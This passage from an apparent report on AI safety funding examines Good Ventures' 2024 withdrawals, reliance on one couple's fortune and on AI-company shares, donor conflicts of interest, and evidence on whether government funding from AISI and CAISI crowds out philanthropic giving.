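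### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

Donors can also stop funding a subject while they have plenty of money. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, would end its support for several subjects, including the welfare of wild animals and farmed invertebrates, and the possible moral status of digital minds. Moskovitz explained that he and Tuna had limited time and attention for defending controversial grants, and that such grants could also harm their other work.

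Their AI safety giving more than doubled the following year, but some organisations close to the field lost funding. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, had depended on Open Philanthropy for much of its income. By the end of 2024 it was asking the public for donations to stay open.

A grantee in one of these subjects could lose its funder even if its work was excellent. Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended many of the earlier grants, but after the decision they could only try to interest other donors. By contrast, a minister who changes an institute's remit has to answer questions about it in Parliament.

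### One couple's fortune

Coefficient Giving still depends mainly on Tuna and Moskovitz, who had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025. At that time, Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion. The couple had more in donor-advised funds, which hold money that must eventually go to charity, with no deadline.

If their AI giving reaches $1 billion a year and their other giving stays at roughly $450 million, the money in Good Ventures would last about seven years without investment returns, and the full $21 billion would last about 14. That is much longer than any government plan, but the couple have not promised the money to AI safety. Good Ventures has to use its $10 billion for charity of some kind, while the other $11 billion still belongs to Moskovitz.

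Share prices affect the couple's giving too. In 2022, after markets fell, Open Philanthropy cut its planned support from $500 million to $350 million for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. A similar fall would now put pressure on AI grants, which have become a much larger part of the total.

Coefficient Giving is looking for more donors, but the two large pooled funds that Forbes India describes are for reducing lead poisoning and promoting economic growth, so they would not replace the couple's AI grants.

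### Money that depends on AI companies' shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer calculated that their pledges would be worth $37.8 billion if each co-founder owned about 1.8% of the company and it listed at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The pledges would be worth half as much if the valuation halved.

None of this is yet income for a safety group. The founders first have to sell or donate shares, then choose causes and recipients. They could put the shares in a donor-advised fund and take years to decide who gets the money. Adding the $37.8 billion to a total of philanthropic funding would therefore count the value of shares as if it were funding.

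In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of their shares. If they had sold the full amount and given a tenth of it to AI safety, the $600 million would have exceeded what the eight main funders committed in 2025. But Transformer reported that would-be buyers struggled to find sellers, apparently because many employees expect the company to become more valuable. Staff who keep their shares may have more to give later if the company's value rises, or much less if it falls.

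Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy is just as uncertain because, as Stan notes, it depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings.

A shortage of cash is a greater risk to the OpenAI Foundation's grants than a fall in the value of its assets. Its $1 billion of grants in 2026 equals 0.6% of the $167 billion it held in OpenAI shares and rights at the end of 2025. Even after a 90% fall, the holding would cover more than 16 years of grants at that rate. But the foundation must find buyers for its shares before it can spend their value, and selling a large number could push the price down. Its board can also choose causes other than AI safety, which already receive most of the money.

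### Donors who profit from the companies under scrutiny

Many of these future donors would gain if the companies their grantees examine did well. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But a reviewer with no shares can still worry about losing future donations from Anthropic's employees. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the revision, noted that those employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

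METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It can keep this rule while other donors are able to fund it, but doing so would be much harder if AI wealth became the field's main source of money.

Groups that want to slow AI down have the most reason to worry about their funding. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is hard to test, because a funder might also refuse if it doubted the campaign would work. The couple who fund Coefficient Giving had a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, just over 2% of their $21 billion fortune, and had already moved it into a nonprofit vehicle. That makes personal profit an unlikely motive, though it doesn't rule out sympathy for the company.

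Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. This is exaggerated for present grants, which come mostly from an older Facebook fortune, but it fairly describes the money people expect next. If a serious accident destroyed confidence in an AI company, its shares would fall and donors who hold them would have less to give, just when the public most needed outside investigators.

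### Whether philanthropy is the steadier source

Before 2023, Open Philanthropy was a steadier source of AI safety funding than governments almost by default, because it gave year after year while governments paid for very little. Other donors didn't fit the common view that donors are steadier than governments because they don't face elections. Elon Musk had moved on to OpenAI, and the Future Fund lasted nine months.

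From 2023 to 2026, government funding varied less from year to year than philanthropic funding. The largest fall in AISI's planned budget was 13%, and CAISI's allocation seems to have stayed close to $10 million. Open Philanthropy's published technical grants, excluding those for evaluations, fell by around 60% between 2022 and 2024, and its broader AI safety giving has since increased about sixfold. Increases also carry a risk, because a group that doubles its staff on a 2026 grant will need similar money when that grant ends.

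The claim is better supported when applied to the purpose of the funding, at least in comparison with the United States. Since 2025, Coefficient Giving has changed its name but kept broadly the same aims in AI safety, while CAISI has had to adapt to new instructions several times. AISI's stability of purpose is closer to Coefficient Giving's. It narrowed its remit once but continued its core work on dangerous capabilities.

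Philanthropic money is more stable than government money mainly for organisations that already have a large grant. Epoch AI has funding for three years, whereas AISI recommended that projects it funded directly through the Alignment Project last four to six months. Neither source gives any security to an organisation still looking for its first grant.

Public and philanthropic funding tend to fail for different reasons. Britain announced its £100 million taskforce five months after FTX collapsed, and the White House's orders to CAISI did not reduce funding for Coefficient Giving's grantees. A research group with substantial income from both sources would be safer than one that relied on only one, but most evaluation nonprofits get too little from governments to keep their staff if a major donor stops giving.

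## Has public money displaced philanthropic money?

Public money has probably displaced little philanthropic money so far. Donors gave much more after governments began funding AI safety, and most independent groups still rely on donations. Some displacement is possible, because donors might have given even more if governments had stayed out. Displacement is more likely in Britain, where the public budget is large compared with the budgets of local nonprofits, than in the United States.

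### Measuring against what donors would have given

Public money crowds out private giving when it causes donors to give less than they otherwise would have. If donors give 50p less for each extra £1 the government spends, the rate of crowding out is 50%.

Suppose donors gave £5 million to alignment research last year and would give £10 million this year if there were no public money. The government then adds £4 million.

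| Effect on donors | Donors give | Government gives | Total | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10m | £4m | £14m | 0% |
| Partial | £7m | £4m | £11m | 75% |
| Full | £6m | £4m | £10m | 100% |
| They give more (crowding in) | £11m | £4m | £15m | –25% |

Donors give more than last year's £5 million in every row, even where the government's £4 million adds nothing to the total. Crowding out is therefore possible even when government and philanthropic funding are both rising.

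*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) gives the example of a natural disaster, after which governments and donors both give more to the Red Cross. This makes it look as if public money attracts donations. Rapid progress in AI probably had a similar effect from 2023 by alarming ministers and donors at the same time.

### Why a donor might give less, or more

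In the simplest theory, donors care about how much a charity can spend but not about where the money comes from. If the government takes £4 million from them in taxes and gives it to the charity, they cut their gifts by £4 million, so crowding out is complete.

Andreoni points out that full crowding out requires donors to be "pure altruists". Crowding out is only partial if people also enjoy giving (economists call this a "warm glow") or want others to see them give, because they won't treat government money as a full replacement for their own.

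A government grant can also attract donations. Donors who know little about a charity may take the grant as a sign that the charity is good. Or the grant may pay the fixed costs of a new project, so that other donors no longer fear it will collapse for lack of money. Fundraisers for large projects often secure about 30% of the target from a few big donors before they announce the campaign.

The Alignment Project resembles such a campaign. AISI and a few partners provided the first money, and others joined after the UK government invited them to contribute. But some of the partners might have spent their money on AI safety anyway.

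EA-linked funders compare causes by results, which makes them closer to pure altruists than most donors, so they should react more strongly to public money. In an example from another field, Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger told Smith that his organisation doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because that cause is less neglected.

Such a donor would leave AI safety only if public money made the best remaining projects there worse than the best ones elsewhere. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving still thought the field was far from that point. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to fighting climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024.

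### What studies of charities have found

The best-known American estimate comes from *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011). They studied tax returns from 8,062 charities between 1985 and 2002, mostly in human services, housing and similar work. To get around the disaster problem, they used a statistical method called instrumental variables to try to isolate changes in grants unrelated to a charity's own circumstances.

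One study found that an extra $1,000 in government grants reduced private giving by $727. The fall happened because charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost them $772 in gifts. Donors responded to the grant itself by giving $45 more on average. Counting the money saved on fundraising, a typical charity ended up $410 better off.

*Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?*, an earlier paper by the same economists, found a fall in fundraising among arts and social service organisations. One explanation is that many managers set a yearly target and stop asking for money once they reach it.

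Results elsewhere vary. In a study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, Andreoni and Payne found crowding out of close to 100%, about two-thirds of it because charities reduced their fundraising. British evidence points against crowding out. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) examined 5,071 applications for National Lottery grants. It compared income changes at charities that won grants with those at charities that lost, including some with similar scores.

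The lottery grants did not fully crowd out other income, and the benefits lasted after the grant ended. For charities with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million, there was some evidence that £1 of grant funding raised total income by more than £1. The median grant was about £139,000, which is within the range of grant sizes in AISI's Challenge Fund.

AISI could run a similar study of the applicants it shortlisted for the Alignment Project. If those it rejected later raised much more from donors than similar applicants it funded, AISI's money probably replaced donations.

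The answer depends heavily on the method. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017) combined earlier studies and found that an extra $1 of government support reduced donations by an average of $0.64 in experiments. In data from outside the laboratory, donations rose by $0.06.

Laboratory experiments make the government's contribution unusually obvious, whereas real donors often don't know what a charity gets from the government. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes an experiment in which some participants had $18 and their partners $2, while others had $15 and their partners $5. A participant who cared only about the partner's final sum would give $3 less in the second case.

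### Applying the estimates to AI safety

These estimates are a poor guide to AI safety funding. The American figures cover grants but exclude payments for services under government contracts, and most public AI safety money pays for government staff, computing and contracts.

Andreoni and colleagues cite Canadian evidence that foundations gave less to charities that received government grants, perhaps because foundations already know which charities are good. AI safety depends on a few well-informed foundations, so government funding could displace a larger share of private giving than it does for ordinary charities.

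But crowding out at one charity doesn't always mean less money for the whole field. If a research group wins a public grant and asks Coefficient Giving for less, Coefficient Giving can give the difference to another AI safety group, so the field as a whole still gains.

Public money could even increase philanthropic funding for some grantees. Coefficient Giving says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. A dollar from another funder can therefore let a grantee accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. If a group counts public money in the same way, a £200,000 grant from AISI could let it accept another £200,000 from Good Ventures.

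The research on fundraising also suggests a weakness in AISI's requirement that projects be impossible without its money. The rule covers only the funded project, so a nonprofit could still respond to the grant by applying for less money elsewhere. AISI could reduce this effect by asking grantees to keep applying to other funders for the rest of their work.

### The case that public money is now the base

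*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history built from 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, claims that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". It lists about $159 million for AISI and the taskforce before it, $74 million for Safeguarded AI, and smaller sums from Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU. These total about $339 million, nearly twice the $177 million in individual Open Philanthropy grants that it found.

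The case that public money has displaced philanthropic money is strongest for technical research in 2023 and 2024. AISI and its predecessor may have spent about £50 million ($67 million) a year, while Open Philanthropy published $43 million of technical grants in 2023, excluding evaluations, and reported about $50 million in 2024. Support from several governments also makes the field less vulnerable to a change of mind by the couple who are Open Philanthropy's main funders.

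However, the tally counts the £100 million announced for the British taskforce as a grant, although much of it paid for a government team. It also lists only about $335 million in itemised grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. Even by its own figures, four philanthropic funders have given at least $506 million over the years, well above the government total. If governments took the lead in technical research, they lost it in 2025, when Coefficient Giving committed $157 million to such work and AISI's whole budget was $88 million.

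*EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* makes the more modest claim that growing government funding is one of the forces that could limit the influence of donors who work at Anthropic, which the essay presents as a concern. Government funding could have this effect even if it pays for much less than half of the work.

### The case that public money pays for different work

Supporters of this position, including the British government in its founding plan for AISI, have published only parts of it, so the full position has to be reconstructed.

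The strongest case against displacement is that each kind of money makes the other more useful. Officials with security clearance can test whether a model helps people build weapons, while donors pay campaigners to demand that such tests become compulsory. If so, donors would have no reason to cut their grants when AISI's budget rises, and might increase them.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a gap that philanthropy could fill. It praises the British and American institutes for testing models before release but points out that the arrangements are voluntary.

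The argument is weaker for evaluation tools and alignment research, which governments and philanthropists both fund. It is also weaker for staff, because the same person might be qualified to work as a government tester or a nonprofit researcher, even if the two jobs involve different work.

### The case that philanthropy is still the base

Coefficient Giving defends its position as a major funder of AI safety, but presents it partly as a problem. In October 2025, it wrote that it and Good Ventures provided a large share of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. It said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety, because Good Ventures had chosen not to fund some good projects. One example was conservative policy groups, some of which might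 not suit Good Ventures.

The article appeals for private donors and describes governments mainly as users of work that donors have funded. It says that national institutes have adopted benchmarks that Coefficient Giving supported, including Cybench, which was created at Stanford and tests hacking skills, and LAB-Bench, which tests biological skills. Developers and institutes use such tests to check models before release. AISI researchers also work on AI control methods that Redwood Research pioneered with Coefficient Giving's support.

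People have also moved from philanthropically funded programs into government. Coefficient Giving says that MATS graduates have gone on to work in the US government and that BlueDot Impact has trained people who now work at AISI.

Coefficient Giving has an interest in giving this account, but some of its critics agree that it dominates the field. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that most independent scrutiny of AI companies depends on one group of donors with close ties to Anthropic, and that this concentration threatens the scrutiny's independence. It puts Coefficient Giving's share at 30% to 40% of all tracked funding, using a long-run total that is probably too low.

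This position does not account for government institutes, which are part of the field but do not depend on donors to stay open. Independent research and advocacy could depend on philanthropy even if official testing does not.

### Did donors give less as public budgets rose?

Philanthropic giving rose overall. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety more than doubled in 2025 and will probably almost triple in 2026. AI safety's share of its giving will also grow, from about a third in 2025 to about half in 2026, if its total giving for the year reaches the $2 billion that Smith reported. A funder that thought governments were handling the problem adequately would probably have moved money to other causes.

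The best evidence for displacement is that Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding evaluations, fell by about 60% from 2022 to 2024, while Britain was setting up AISI. But the collapse of FTX had made Open Philanthropy more cautious. It later admitted that it had been slow to recognise that better AI models made technical safety research more worthwhile.

Donors also kept funding evaluation, which doesn't fit displacement well. Governments had entered that field most visibly, so displacement should have led donors to cut evaluation grants first. Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents in 2024. That October, when AISI was almost a year old, other philanthropists promised about $38 million for a joint evaluation project by METR and RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

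The totals could still hide some crowding out. If the American crowding-out rate of 73% applied to AISI's $88 million budget for 2025/26, donors would have given about $64 million more without that budget. The eight main funders would have committed about $563 million in 2025 instead of $499 million. Nobody could confidently detect a $64 million shortfall in a year when Coefficient Giving's commitments rose by $183 million.

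Public money could displace at most roughly $131 million in donations in 2026, which is all of that year's public spending on a fairly strict count. That equals about 7% of the philanthropic commitments expected that year, though a larger share of actual payments. This is too little to change who pays for most of the field, but it could matter in a narrow area such as testing for biological risks.

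Coefficient Giving does not mention public budgets among the reasons it gives for its growth. This makes it less likely that the growth was a direct response to governments, though a funder may not know what it would have done if AISI had not existed.

### Do independent groups now live on public money?

Most independent nonprofits that publish enough information to judge show no sign that public money has displaced philanthropic money. Epoch AI's *Support Us*, for example, records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

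Apollo Research may be an exception, if it was the real recipient of AISI's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK. Some university teams also depend on public grants for particular projects. Their universities would survive without the money, but researchers on short contracts might lose their jobs.

Small groups have even fewer alternatives. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform, asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and was refused. He wrote in May 2026 that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". This is only one case, and his project may not have deserved the money. But AISI was not an alternative by then, because all three of its grant programmes had closed to applications.

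### Britain and the United States

Displacement is more plausible in Britain. A contract as large as the one with Rethink Priorities UK can transform a British group's finances and make a donor's next grant seem less urgent. AISI also competes with local groups for staff.

British groups get much of their money from American donors. If AISI paid for more research in London, Coefficient Giving might move some of its grants to California. That would reduce donations to British groups without reducing total giving to AI safety.

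In the United States, CAISI is too small to displace much philanthropic money. Its funding for fiscal 2026 is capped at $10 million, less than half of Epoch's latest grant from Coefficient Giving. Even if every dollar replaced a donation, CAISI would reduce philanthropists' expected commitments for 2026 by less than 1%. Most of its money probably pays for its own staff.

A much larger CAISI could change this only if it paid for more outside work. The administration's fiscal 2027 request adds so little money for outside research that it gives donors no reason to stop supporting American groups.

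### What would stop if either source ended

If public money ended, Britain would lose its classified testing and its official advice on what new models can do. Philanthropists could afford to cover AISI's budget, but they could not provide its security clearances or its place in government. Safeguarded AI would probably stop, and the International AI Safety Report would need a new secretariat.

If philanthropic money ended, Epoch, Redwood and Resolution would have to close or shrink once their existing grants ran out, unless they found another funder. Most advocacy and training would stop too. Governments could pay for some of the research, but only if they increased their grant budgets several times over.

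According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may exaggerate its difficulties, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full when a donor promises it. Still, AISI was already operating in 2024, and public money did not replace the missing donations. Redwood drew on its reserves, which had fallen by almost half in two years, to $6.5 million. At that rate of spending, they would have lasted a little over two more years, but Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025.

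Government testing would also suffer if donations ended, though more slowly. At least one government unit was among the intended users of Hawk, METR's free platform for running large numbers of evaluations, according to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Officials could keep using the current version but would have to pay for improvements themselves. They would also need new benchmarks as models mastered the old ones, and would have fewer donor-trained researchers to hire.
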